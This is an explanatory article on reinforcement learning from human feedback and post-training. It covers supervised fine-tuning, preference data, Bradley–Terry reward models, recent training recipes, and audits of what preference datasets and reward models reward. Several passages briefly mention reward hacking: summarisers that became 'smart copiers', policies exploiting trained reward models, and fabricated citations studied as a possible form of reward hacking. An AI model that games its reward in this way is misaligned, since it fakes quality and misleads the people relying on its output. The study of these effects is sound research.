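# The Components of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback and What Each One Does

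## The stages of training and the two meanings of "RLHF"

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of what it does. In its best-known form, people compare responses from a language model, and a second model learns to predict which response they will prefer. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) then shifts the language model towards responses that the second model scores highly. OpenAI used the method for its InstructGPT models in early 2022 and for ChatGPT at the end of that year. The term "RLHF" has since broadened, and can now mean this procedure, any training on preferences, or everything that developers do to a language model after its initial training on text.

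Developers call this last and broadest process post-training. It has several parts, most of them optional. Explaining why a chatbot flatters users, refuses requests or repeats itself has to start with finding out which parts its developers used.

### What a base model lacks

Post-training starts from a base model, a language model that has so far been trained only to predict text. Given a passage, a base model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, and drawing one token after another produces a continuation. In an example from his textbook, the RLHF Book (in print since July 2026), Nathan Lambert gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The continuation began with George W. Bush, moved on to the governor of Florida, and ended with unrelated web-page text about plant breeders' rights and the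 calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built by post-training the same base model, answered the same prompt with Bush's name and dates in office, then stopped.

Both outputs contain the right name. The base model's output reads like a scraped web page because the model learned to continue web pages. A base model may also follow "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?", since questions on the web often come in lists.

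*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), the InstructGPT paper, calls the text-prediction objective "misaligned" because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Careful prompting partly compensates for this. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best introductory text to put before prompts to GPT-3, OpenAI's base model at the time. Human judges preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time when GPT-3 had no such text, and 71% of the time when it did.

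### The classic recipe

The InstructGPT paper divides its method into three steps, but it is easier to follow as four, because collecting the comparisons and training a model on them can go wrong independently.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the base model to reproduce responses that contractors wrote by hand for about 13,000 prompts. SFT uses the same next-token prediction loss as pretraining, but on good answers instead of web pages. The resulting model answers in the style of an assistant. In current practice, SFT also teaches the chat template, a set of markers that separate the developer's instructions, the user's turn and the assistant's turn.

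SFT can also make reinforcement learning possible, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model already produces occasionally. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes a model that was supposed to issue search queries. Before SFT, every query was malformed and failed the format check in the same way, so the reward stayed flat. After a short SFT run on a few hundred well-formed examples, some attempts passed and others failed, which gave the algorithm a difference to learn from even though the reward function was unchanged.

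A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training. The SFT checkpoint generates most of the responses that people compare, and it is the starting point for both the reward model and the final model. A frozen copy of it also serves as the reference model, and training discourages the final model from drifting away from this copy. A quirk in the SFT data can therefore affect the final model in several ways.

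OpenAI's earlier paper on summarization, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), gives three reasons why SFT, which trains a model to imitate human text, is not enough to produce good text. The imitation loss doesn't distinguish important errors, such as an invented fact, from trivial ones, such as the wrong choice among synonyms. It also pushes the model to imitate every demonstration, including the poor ones. Finally, a model that has only ever continued human text can do worse when it has to continue its own.

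The second stage collects human judgements. Ouyang and colleagues took 33,000 prompts, generated between four and nine responses to each with their models, and asked contractors to rank them. Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons because one ordering of nine responses contains 36 pairs. The output is preference data, meaning prompts with two or more responses and a label for which one the judge thought better.

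The third stage uses the preference data to train a reward model. The reward model starts as the SFT model, with the last layer replaced so that it outputs a single score for a whole response instead of probabilities for the next token. Training fits these scores to the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two responses' scores determines the probability that a person prefers one to the other. The trained reward model can then score millions of responses without anyone reading them, which is its purpose but also causes many problems later.

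In the fourth stage the language model takes on a new name. Reinforcement learning calls whatever chooses the actions a policy. For a language model the action is a response, so the policy is the model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Ouyang and colleagues fed this stage the SFT model, the reward model and 31,000 prompts that carried neither labels nor example answers. The loop runs as follows:

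1. Draw a prompt, and let the policy write a response.
2. Score the response with the reward model.
3. Subtract a penalty, of strength β, for how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's (the KL penalty).
4. Adjust the policy so that responses with a good net score become more likely, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps each adjustment small.

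The final stage produces the finished assistant. Plain PPO lowered the results of OpenAI's model on some public benchmarks, so the team mixed a little of the original text-prediction training into PPO. This reversed most of the decline and hardly changed how much the judges liked the responses. Developers can also repeat the later stages by collecting new comparisons of the newest policy's responses, training a new reward model, and running PPO again.

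The judges rated GPT-3 lowest, then GPT-3 with the crafted introduction, then the SFT model, and the PPO models highest. They preferred responses from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) to those from GPT-3 with 175 billion. The test prompts came from people who were already using early InstructGPT models, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. Ouyang and colleagues repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3 itself, and the results barely changed.

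### Where the recipe came from

The core idea of RLHF predates its use in chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train systems on tasks where people can recognise success but cannot easily demonstrate it or write it down as a formula, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. Reinforcement learning needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, so having a person score every attempt was impractical. Instead, they had contractors compare pairs of video clips a second or two long, fitted a reward function to the choices, and trained the robot to maximise that reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment. The backflip and other novel behaviours each took about an hour of human time, and the same method trained agents to play Atari games without access to the score.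 There was no SFT stage because nobody supplied demonstrations.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to language, using a version of GPT-2 and the KL penalty. When the task was to continue a story in a given style, people preferred the model trained on 5,000 comparisons to the original 86% of the time. Summarisation went less well. After 60,000 comparisons, the models had become what the paper calls "smart copiers", which copied whole sentences from the source and skipped the preamble. Copied sentences are likely to be accurate, and some labellers apparently checked for copying instead of checking accuracy directly. This is an early case of optimisation fitting the labellers' habits rather than the quality the researchers wanted.

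Stiennon and colleagues returned to summarization a year later. They supervised the labellers more closely and first trained the policy with SFT on Reddit posts and their summaries. In 61% of comparisons, people preferred the summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to those written by Reddit users. The figure for a purely supervised model ten times larger was 43%. InstructGPT mostly broadened the method from this single task to whatever customers typed in.

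### Two senses of the word

In the strict sense, RLHF means training a reward model on human judgements and using reinforcement learning to optimise the reward it gives. SFT is a preparatory step that Christiano and colleagues skipped, as did Ziegler and colleagues in their summarisation work.

In the broad sense, RLHF means any post-training on preferences, or simply all post-training. Lambert traces this usage to the success of ChatGPT. OpenAI credited RLHF in its announcement, and for some months in 2023 most of the interest in post-training focused on RLHF. Lambert himself divides post-training into instruction tuning (another name for SFT), preference fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and he places RLHF within preference fine-tuning. But his textbook, the RLHF Book, also uses the term more loosely. It calls fine-tuning on a model's own best-scoring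 samples the most basic RLHF technique, even though this involves no reinforcement learning algorithm.

This loose usage matters when someone makes a causal claim. In the strict sense, "RLHF makes models sycophantic" is a claim about a reward model and an optimiser, which an experimenter can test by removing them. In the broad sense, it means little more than that finished chatbots are more sycophantic than base models, which doesn't identify the cause. People have confused the two senses, most famously when they blamed RLHF for the narrow range of outputs from text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that had never been through reinforcement learning. It is safer to keep "RLHF" for the strict sense and say "post-training" for the rest.

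### Cases on the boundary

A fair way to test whether a borderline method counts as RLHF is to check it against each word in the name. "Reinforcement" should mean that the policy generates its own responses and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. "Human" should mean that people made the judgements. "Feedback" should mean an evaluation of a response rather than an example answer to copy.

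Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs with a classification loss, without a separate reward model or new samples. When people label the pairs, "human" and "feedback" describe the method accurately, but "reinforcement" does not. Those who still call it RLHF reasonably argue that DPO is derived from the same objective that PPO optimises in the classic recipe, so only the training method differs. But an investigator may want to vary the training method. A DPO model gets no feedback on its own current mistakes unless someone collects new pairs.

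Fine-tuning on highly rated samples is a borderline case of RLHF. The model writes many responses, a person or a reward model rates them, and the best become SFT data. The method uses feedback, and the feedback is human if people rated the responses or trained the reward model. To see how far "reinforcement" applies, let f(x, y) = 1 if the filter keeps response y to prompt x, and 0 if it does not. The first training step on the kept samples follows the average of f(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) over the policy's own samples, where π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to y and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction of change in the weights that raises it fastest. Up to a constant factor, this is also the update of the simplest reinforcement learning algorithm when the reward is f. After that step the methods differ, because the policy has changed and the samples no longer come from it. The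 discarded responses never contribute to the update. If the samples came from another model, even the first step does not match, and the method is plain imitation.

Best-of-n selection samples n responses from the policy at inference time and shows the user the one that the reward model scores highest. The "human feedback" in RLHF applies to this method because the reward model is trained on human feedback, but "reinforcement learning" does not, because the policy's weights never change. Without the selection step, the policy produces the same distribution of responses as before. Best-of-n is therefore a useful experimental control, since it shows the effect of selecting responses by reward model score without optimising the policy.

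In AI feedback, a language model replaces the human labellers. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, the best-known early example, a model compares responses using written principles. The terms "reinforcement" and "feedback" still describe this method, but "human" applies only indirectly, through the people who wrote the principles. The exception is that in Anthropic's original version, people still supplied the labels for helpfulness.

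Reinforcement learning on checkable answers is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term the Tülu 3 team coined in 2024. A program runs the code or compares the final number with the known solution, and the reward depends only on whether the answer is right. RLVR is clearly reinforcement learning, and it uses feedback if a test result counts as a verdict, but that feedback doesn't come from a human. *What Broke & Why* reports that teams working on such tasks often skip preference training altogether, so a model can go through a great deal of reinforcement learning without being trained on human preferences.

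One recent form of preference tuning counts as RLHF in the broad sense, although it uses no reinforcement learning, no human judgment and no feedback on the responses. Finbarr Timbers, who worked on Ai2's 2025 model Olmo 3, describes it in Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*. The developers paired outputs from a larger and a smaller model of the same family and treated the larger model's response as the better one, without having a person or a machine judge the pair. They then trained Olmo 3 on these pairs with DPO.

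### How developers have recombined the parts

Few developers now run the 2022 recipe as OpenAI published it. The stage lists in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) show how much the recipe has changed. The survey is a slide deck that Lambert made, with AI assistance, for a podcast conversation with Timbers, so the lists are outlines more than specifications.

Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, still fits the strict sense of RLHF. After SFT, the model went through several rounds of RLHF. In each, Meta first fine-tuned the model on the samples that a reward model scored highest and then ran PPO. Meta used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety so that developers could set the balance between the two.

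A year later, Llama 3 kept the reward model but dropped reinforcement learning. In each of six rounds, the policy generated several responses per prompt, the reward model selected the best, SFT trained the policy on those, and DPO followed. The reward model was used only to filter responses. Many people call Llama 3 an RLHF model, using the term in its broad sense.

Tülu 3 (November 2024) turned the sequence into three distinct stages that academic groups could copy. SFT used about a million examples, mostly synthetic and drawn in part from other developers' models such as GPT-4o. DPO used about a million preference pairs, and RLVR used roughly 10,000 prompts. Reinforcement learning returned, but it now rewarded correct answers instead of preferred ones, and all the preference data went into DPO. Olmo 3 applied the same three stages to a model that reasons at length before it answers.

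With DeepSeek R1, in January 2025, reinforcement learning on checkable problems became the main part of training. SFT supported it, first by preparing the model for reinforcement learning and then by consolidating what the model had learned from it. RLHF in the strict sense remained in the last reinforcement learning stage, which used reward models for general preferences alongside the reasoning rewards.

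DPO mostly disappeared from the leading recipes around this time, and the two people who surveyed them, Lambert and Timbers, do not quite agree on why. Lambert guesses that DPO helps when the SFT data doesn't match the base model. Olmo 3's SFT data came largely from Qwen and DeepSeek models, whose outputs look quite different from anything its own base model would write, and DPO reduces the problems this causes. A laboratory that makes its SFT data with its own models has less of a mismatch to correct. Timbers suspects that DPO went out of fashion. He points to NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, which kept a traditional RLHF stage after that too had gone out of fashion, and gained a lot from it. Neither explanation rests on a controlled comparison. Lambert calls his a hypothesis, and Timbers doubts that rigorous tests drove the changes.

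Training recipes in 2026 have more stages and more teachers. A teacher is a model whose responses serve as training examples for another model, the student. The survey *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) lists training on a teacher's written-out reasoning among the standard pipelines, with datasets ranging from about 10,000 examples to more than a million. In a newer variant, on-policy distillation, the student writes its own response and the teacher supplies the probabilities the student should have assigned at each token. Xiaomi used this method for MiMo Flash v2, training about six specialist teachers and merging their skills into one student. DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra each used ten or more teachers.

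Not every developer followed this sequence. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, went straight from text-only SFT to joint reinforcement learning on text and images. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on another Chinese model, describes SFT followed by three reinforcement learning stages, for reasoning, agent tasks and general conversation. The reasoning stage has no KL penalty, because the developers found that the model improved faster without it. Only the general stage resembles classic RLHF, and its reward combines fixed rules, trained reward models, and language models that write evaluations. According to the report, trained reward models give a steadier signal than language-model judges but are easier for the policy to exploit. This stage also uses human-written responses as examples of style, because training on machine output alone tended to produce verbose and formulaic prose.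 Much of the human contribution to GLM-5's last reinforcement learning stage is writing, whereas OpenAI in 2022 used human writing at the start of the process and human judgments at the end.

GLM-5 then goes through a final stage of on-policy distillation, with its own earlier checkpoints as teachers, because each round of training had made it lose some of what it had learned in earlier rounds.

*ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar order of stages for a smaller model, with chat and style left to the fourth and last reinforcement learning stage. The SFT stage used 660 billion tokens, so for some developers SFT is no longer a small step before the main training.

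Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), from October, uses SFT, then on-policy distillation from the larger Muse Spark, then reinforcement learning on several objectives at once, one of which is called RLHF. *Limite 1B* (2026), from November, shows that DPO is still in use. This small model is first distilled from a teacher, then trained with one pass of DPO over a fixed dataset, and then alternates between reinforcement learning and SFT. Its developers average the weights from before and after SFT, because SFT adds skills but disrupts what the model learned through reinforcement learning.

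The table sets the recipes side by side. A dash means that the published outline lists no such part.

| Recipe | Supervised fine-tuning | Use of preferences | Reinforcement learning | Distillation as a separate stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | Human demonstrations | One reward model | PPO on the reward model | – |
| Llama 2 (2023) | Before RLHF | Two reward models: helpfulness, safety | PPO, in rounds | – |
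| Llama 3 (2024) | On samples the reward model picked, in rounds | Reward model as filter, then DPO | – | – |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | About 1M examples, mostly synthetic | DPO | Checkable answers | – |
| DeepSeek R1 (2025) | Before and between reinforcement learning stages | Reward models in the last reinforcement learning stage | Checkable answers, then mixed | Last step, from R1 into other models |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | Largely other models' outputs | DPO on larger-versus-smaller pairs | Checkable answers | – |
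| Kimi K2.5 (2026) | Text only | – | Joint text and vision | – |
| *GLM-5* (2026) | Chat, reasoning, agent tasks | Reward models and model judges in the general stage | Reasoning, agent tasks, general | Last stage, from own checkpoints |
| *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) | Synthetic and human data | Reward models, as one objective | Several objectives | From Muse Spark |
| *Limite 1B* (2026) | Short runs between reinforcement learning phases | One epoch of DPO | In several phases | First stage, from a teacher |

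It is harder to say what a component did when a model learns from a teacher model. Muse Glimmer's developers collected example responses from the larger Muse Spark partway through its reinforcement learning and RLHF runs, and kept those that had scored above a threshold. A student trained on such examples is influenced by a reward model it never trained against, so some of the effect of human preferences would remain even if its own training had no preference stages. Even the base model does not fully fit the definition, because Muse Glimmer learned to predict text largely by matching Muse Spark's probabilities and saw demonstrations of agents at work before post-training officially began.

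The presence of a stage in a recipe does not prove that the stage did much. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, reports that one of its SFT checkpoints, before any reinforcement learning, beat the public release of GLM-4.5-Air by 24.2 points on IFBench, a test of following instructions. The public release had been through reinforcement learning. It scored 5.7 points higher than the checkpoint on GPQA, a test of hard science questions. The Rufus-Air developers did not run the same benchmarks at every stage, and they decline to credit any single stage with the changes they saw.

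Intermediate checkpoints help most here, but commercial developers seldom release them. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) examines whether post-training makes models invent references. It uses two versions of Tülu 3 and one of OLMo 2, for which anyone can download the base model, the SFT checkpoint, the preference-tuned checkpoint and the final model. This test is impossible with closed models, because no base model is available for comparison and models that differ in training are also different products.

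## Preference data and the reward model

In the classic recipe, labellers' comparisons affect the policy only through the reward model's scores. Labellers' choices can differ from what people value, and the reward model can learn those choices incorrectly, so its scores may not accurately measure human values, although people often describe them that way.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot why lightning never strikes the same place twice. Answer A corrects the mistake and explains that lightning often strikes the same place, especially if there is a tall building there. Answer B accepts the premise and confidently explains it. People who ask questions generally want true answers, so they would value A more. Suppose also that labellers who compare A with B choose B 73% of the time, because many of them believe the myth or find B more pleasant to read. The reward model learns only from these choices,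 so it gives B the higher score.

Labels also depend on what the developer asks for. During training, OpenAI told its InstructGPT labellers to put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluation, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because that was what the researchers really cared about. The same person could label the same pair differently under the two instructions. The labellers had not written most of the prompts, so they had to guess what the user wanted. Ouyang and colleagues therefore describe their model as aligned to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than to any broader notion of "human values".

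The usual justification for using a single score is a 1947 theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that one number per outcome can represent a person's preferences if they meet a few conditions, such as never preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Lambert argues in *Lecture 8* of his course on post-training that labellers' preferences meet almost none of these conditions. They drift during the work, depend on how the interface frames the choice, and combine many qualities that one number cannot keep apart. This is a good reason to doubt that the score measures what people value, but the score can still be useful for training. Labellers who had contributed no training data preferred InstructGPT, which was trained with such a score, to GPT-3 about as often as labellers who had.

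### How developers collect comparisons

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, choosing people who did well on a screening test of their sensitivity to different groups' preferences and their ability to spot harmful text. It gave them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Even so, two labellers agreed on the better response only 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues considered this quite high, and the researchers on OpenAI's earlier summarization project had agreed with each other about as often.

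Disagreement among labellers limits how well any reward model can predict their choices, since no score can match both sides. OpenAI split its labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by the remaining group. The small drop suggests that the models had mostly learned preferences the labellers shared, though all the labellers had passed the same screening test.

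Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of the RLHF Book, describes the usual ways to collect preferences. A labeller reads a conversation and two responses, then rates them on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Anthropic's early scale had eight points, with no midpoint for a tie, while the public comparison site Arena lets people choose a tie. Most developers then discard the strength of the preference and keep only which response was preferred. Some instead collect ratings of single responses and build pairs from them. Others show their own users two responses and record which one they pick. A program can also make pairs where the better response is easy to check, for example by treating a poem that follows the instruction "start each sentence with the letter g" as better than one that ignores it.

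Human comparisons are expensive. According to Lambert, a smaller contract costs about $500,000 and might run for six weeks, with a new batch of data each week. The developer often discards much of the early data while it and the contractor work out what they want. Many teams therefore use AI labels or someone else's reward model instead. As of 2026, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it, so outsiders can seldom check whether a model's behaviour comes from its labels.

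Developers also have to decide which model's responses to compare. They generally prefer on-policy data, here meaning responses from the model they are training (the policy) or from a recent checkpoint of it. The reward model will have to score the policy's responses, and labels on another model's responses may concern differences that never arise in them. On-policy data become outdated as the policy changes during training and begins to write things that nobody has compared. This is one reason Meta collected its Llama 2 comparisons in 14 batches. Lambert admits that the need for on-policy data is not well documented, and much of the case for it rests on what successful developers have done.

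### What a pair can teach

The "chosen" response in a pair is only better than the other response. Even if both are wrong, the reward model can learn from the label which is less wrong. But a label carries no information about a quality that the two responses share. For example, if neither response cites a source, labellers' choices between them cannot show whether they like sources.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, built an audit of preference datasets around this point. They distinguish measurable preferences, which are the ways in which the responses in a dataset's pairs differ, from expressed preferences, which are the differences that predict the label. Their method works as follows:

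1. Convert each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its content, and subtract one response's embedding from the other's.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that here rebuilds each difference from a menu of 32 features, using about four per pair.
3. Have a language model describe each feature in words after reading pairs where it is strong, and drop descriptions that fail a check on other pairs.
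4. Estimate how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, with length held constant.

The first three steps need no labels, and they already show large differences between datasets. PRISM and Community Alignment both instructed people to start conversations guided by their values. PRISM sampled responses from 21 language models with a lot of randomness, and its pairs differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. Community Alignment prompted one model to write four responses with diverse values, and its pairs differ more in content, such as whether they discuss social justice. The way developers generated responses therefore partly determined which preferences the labels could express. This complicates the case for on-policy data, since samples from one policy may be too alike to reveal the preference a developer wants to learn.

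### What public datasets reward

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven widely used datasets, and the table gives some of their results for five. Each number is the percentage-point change in a response's predicted chance of winning when the response has the feature.

| Dataset | Source of the choices | More likely to win | Less likely to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Labellers for Anthropic's early assistant | Direct advice instead of a clarifying question (+7) | Uncertainty or deflection (−14); engaging with violent or illegal requests (−14) |
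| PRISM | Participants in value-guided conversations | Neutral, formal tone (+9) | Declining to give an opinion on a controversial topic (−14) |
| LMArena | Users of the public comparison site | Headings, lists and bold text (+19) | Refusing the request (−31) |
| Community Alignment | Participants in value-guided conversations | Practical steps over abstract advice (+17) | Emphasis on sustainability (−34) |
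| Reddit | Reddit users | Anecdotes and encouragement over guidance (+10) | – |

People in every dataset prefer direct answers that stay on topic, and structured formatting over plain paragraphs. Most other preferences are specific to one dataset, and some conflict. Flippant jokes make a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena but less likely in Anthropic's HH-RLHF. Anthropic's labellers also preferred responses that refused unethical requests, whereas LMArena users voted against refusals more strongly than against anything else. Developers often mix such datasets, so the reward model is trained on conflicting labels.

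The result on sustainability shows that a preference label can be a poor guide to the annotator's values. Three quarters of the Community Alignment annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so general hostility to environmentalism probably does not explain the result. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked, so the annotators were probably marking responses down for digressing. A reward model trained on their choices could learn to penalise any mention of sustainability, even where it is relevant.

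These results are correlations, so a labeller may have been responding to something else that tends to accompany a feature. For the refusal feature, though, the researchers tested how the labels affect a reward model. They trained one model on the original LMArena votes, and others on the same votes with winner and loser swapped in up to 1,000 of the pairs where the feature was strongest. The model trained on the original votes chose the right response to 8.9% of the safety prompts in a benchmark where guessing would score 25%. Swapping 1,000 pairs raised the figure to 46.2%, with no measurable loss elsewhere. Only the labels differed between the models, so the original labels had caused the low safety score.

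Movva and colleagues' audit left out prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and code, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether a response is right. This gap matters for the lightning example because the audit therefore provides little evidence about how often labellers reward a false answer. Other work has found that labellers favour long responses, certain openings and agreement with the user.

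### From choices to scores

The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns choices into numbers. It gives each response to a prompt x a positive strength s, and assumes that a response's chance of winning is its share of the pair's total strength:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = s₁ / (s₁ + s₂)

Scores are easier to work with if they can be negative, so write each strength as the exponential of a score, s = exp(r). Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r₁) gives

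P(y₁ beats y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as the gap grows.

Training looks for the scores that make the labellers' recorded choices as probable as possible. Treating the choices as independent, their joint probability is a product of such terms. Taking the logarithm, averaging over pairs and reversing the sign turns this product into a loss to minimise:

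loss = −average of log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here y_w is the preferred response and y_l is the rejected one. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap is −(1 − σ(gap)), so a pair that the reward model already ranks correctly by a wide margin has almost no effect on training, while a pair it ranks incorrectly has a large effect.

For a single pair it is possible to solve for the gap exactly. Let p be the share of labellers who choose B over A, and d the score of B minus the score of A. The average loss is −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d), and its slope is σ(d) − p. The loss is lowest where the slope is zero, which means that the predicted probability equals the observed share:

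d = log(p / (1 − p))

With p = 0.73, this gives log(0.73 / 0.27), or about 1, so we can give A a score of 1 and B a score of 2. If the nonsense answer C has a score of −1, the model predicts that labellers would choose A over C 88% of the time and B over C 95% of the time.

The last of these figures follows from the other two. B's odds against A are about 2.7 to 1, and A's odds against C are about 7.4 to 1. In a Bradley–Terry model, B's odds against C must be the product of these, about 20 to 1, even if labellers' choices don't match. If labellers preferred B to A, A to C and C to B, no set of scores could fit all three preferences.

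A single score also hides who disagrees. The 73% could mean that every labeller picks B about three times in four, or that 73% of them always pick B and the rest always pick A. Both give a score gap of 1. Movva and colleagues found a case of the second kind in Community Alignment, where annotators on average preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. More labels of the same sort would not help a reward model that gives each response one score, because such a model cannot represent groups with different preferences.

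The comparisons determine the scores only up to a constant. Adding 10 to the scores of all three answers about lightning gives 11, 12 and 9, but every predicted probability stays the same because it depends only on the gaps between scores. Labellers only compare responses to the same prompt, so each prompt can have its own constant c(x), which the data cannot determine. A score of 5 for a poem and 2 for an answer about lightning therefore does not mean that the poem is better. OpenAI dealt with this by shifting its reward model's scores so that the human-written demonstrations averaged zero. The labels do constrain the size of the gaps. Doubling the gap between B and A would change the prediction from 73% to 88%, which would no longer match the labels.

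### How a language model produces a score

A developer could not store a separate score for every possible response, so a network has to compute them. For each position in a text, a language model produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state, which its last layer normally turns into next-token probabilities. The layer that replaces it in a reward model, the scoring head, is a list of weights η as long as the hidden state. The score is a weighted sum:

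r(x, y) = η · φ(x, y)

Here φ(x, y) is typically the hidden state at the end of the response. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives this vector's length as 4,096 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and 12,288 for GPT-3.

If developers trained only the head, training would amount to logistic regression on the difference φ(x, y_w) − φ(x, y_l). Any feature with the same value in both responses would cancel out, so the pair would provide no information about that feature's weight. In practice, developers usually train the rest of the network too, so φ also changes, starting from the features learned in earlier training.

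When OpenAI shuffled all its comparisons together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass over the data, because each response appeared in as many as eight comparisons. OpenAI fixed this by keeping all the comparisons for one prompt in the same training step. It also used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, even for its 175-billion-parameter policy, because training a reward model of the larger size could be unstable.

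### Preferences from before the labels

Pretraining uses far more text than any preference dataset contains, so the starting model probably leaves some trace in the reward model's scores. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) looked for such traces in ten leading open reward models, six built on Meta's Llama 3 family and four on Google's Gemma 2.

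Their method grew out of exhaustive token search, in which a researcher gives the reward model a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", has it score every token in its vocabulary as the answer, and ranks the results. In earlier work, some of the same researchers had found that a Gemma-based reward model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and a Llama-based one to variants of "Freedom". One developer had trained both models on the same preference data.

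To test this more widely, Christian and colleagues wrote 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They took the answer words from a dictionary, compiled and validated by psychologists, that sorts words into agency (individual goals, such as "success" and "skills") and communion (relationships, such as "love" and "friends"). On the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed on the negative questions, so the models were not simply scoring certain words highly regardless of the question. The effect size was 0.40–0.43 standard deviations, which the researchers call medium.

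The difference between Gemma-based and Llama-based models is one of degree, since both had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

The same split appears before any reward model is trained. Christian and colleagues measured the probabilities that small Llama and Gemma language models give to these words as answers. They found the split both in the instruction-tuned versions, from which reward models usually start, and in the base models those versions were tuned from. They also paired every size of Llama 3 up to 70 billion parameters with every size of Gemma 2, and calculated the ratio of the Llama model's probability for a word to the Gemma model's. In all 21 pairings, this ratio was higher for "Freedom"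 than for "Love", and the difference mostly grew with model size.

The developers' training choices could also have played a part. The researchers therefore trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, with identical data, settings and Bradley–Terry loss. On about 77,000 comparisons from the public Skywork collection, the gap between the two models was widest at the start. It narrowed over the first few thousand training steps as the Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words and the Llama-based model raised its scores for communion words. The gap levelled off about a third of the way through training and never closed.

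More data reduced the difference between Llama and Gemma. The researchers varied the number of comparisons from a second collection between 13,000 and 106,000, and it took roughly 100,000 to remove most of the difference. The source of the data made little difference. However, the reward model built from a third starting model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, favoured communion even more than Gemma's did, and the gap between it and the others remained at the largest amount of data. Two reward models from another group also showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, but they are weaker evidence about data quantity because their training included a term that preserves the model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its leanings as well.

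A likely reason for the persistence is that ordinary preference data contain few pairs that bear on freedom and love, so scores on those subjects depend on the network's starting point. The experiments were limited to one-word answers, though earlier searches for longer high-scoring answers gave similar results, and they did not train a policy on the scores. The retraining used low-rank adaptation, which updates only a small set of added weights, and full training might have moved the scores further.

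A reward model's faults can therefore come from its labels, as with the votes against refusals, from the language model it started as, or from its form, which gives each response a single score and so can't represent circular preferences. Relabelling the data and retraining tests whether the labels are at fault, and retraining on the same data from a different language model tests whether the starting model is. In the classic recipe, the policy and the reward model start from the same base model, so switching to a different one changes both.

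### How researchers test reward models

The standard test of a reward model is how often it gives the higher score to the response that the labeller chose, measured on pairs held out from training. This test would not reveal the problem in the lightning example, because a reward model that puts B above A and A above C ranks every pair as most labellers do, even though B is false.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this in *RewardBench 2* by testing against correctness where possible. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas: factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers. In most areas the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions people had asked chatbots, which lowers the risk that a model has trained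 on them. Reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the first RewardBench. The best one listed in the paper averaged 84.1% but scored 66.3% on precise instructions.

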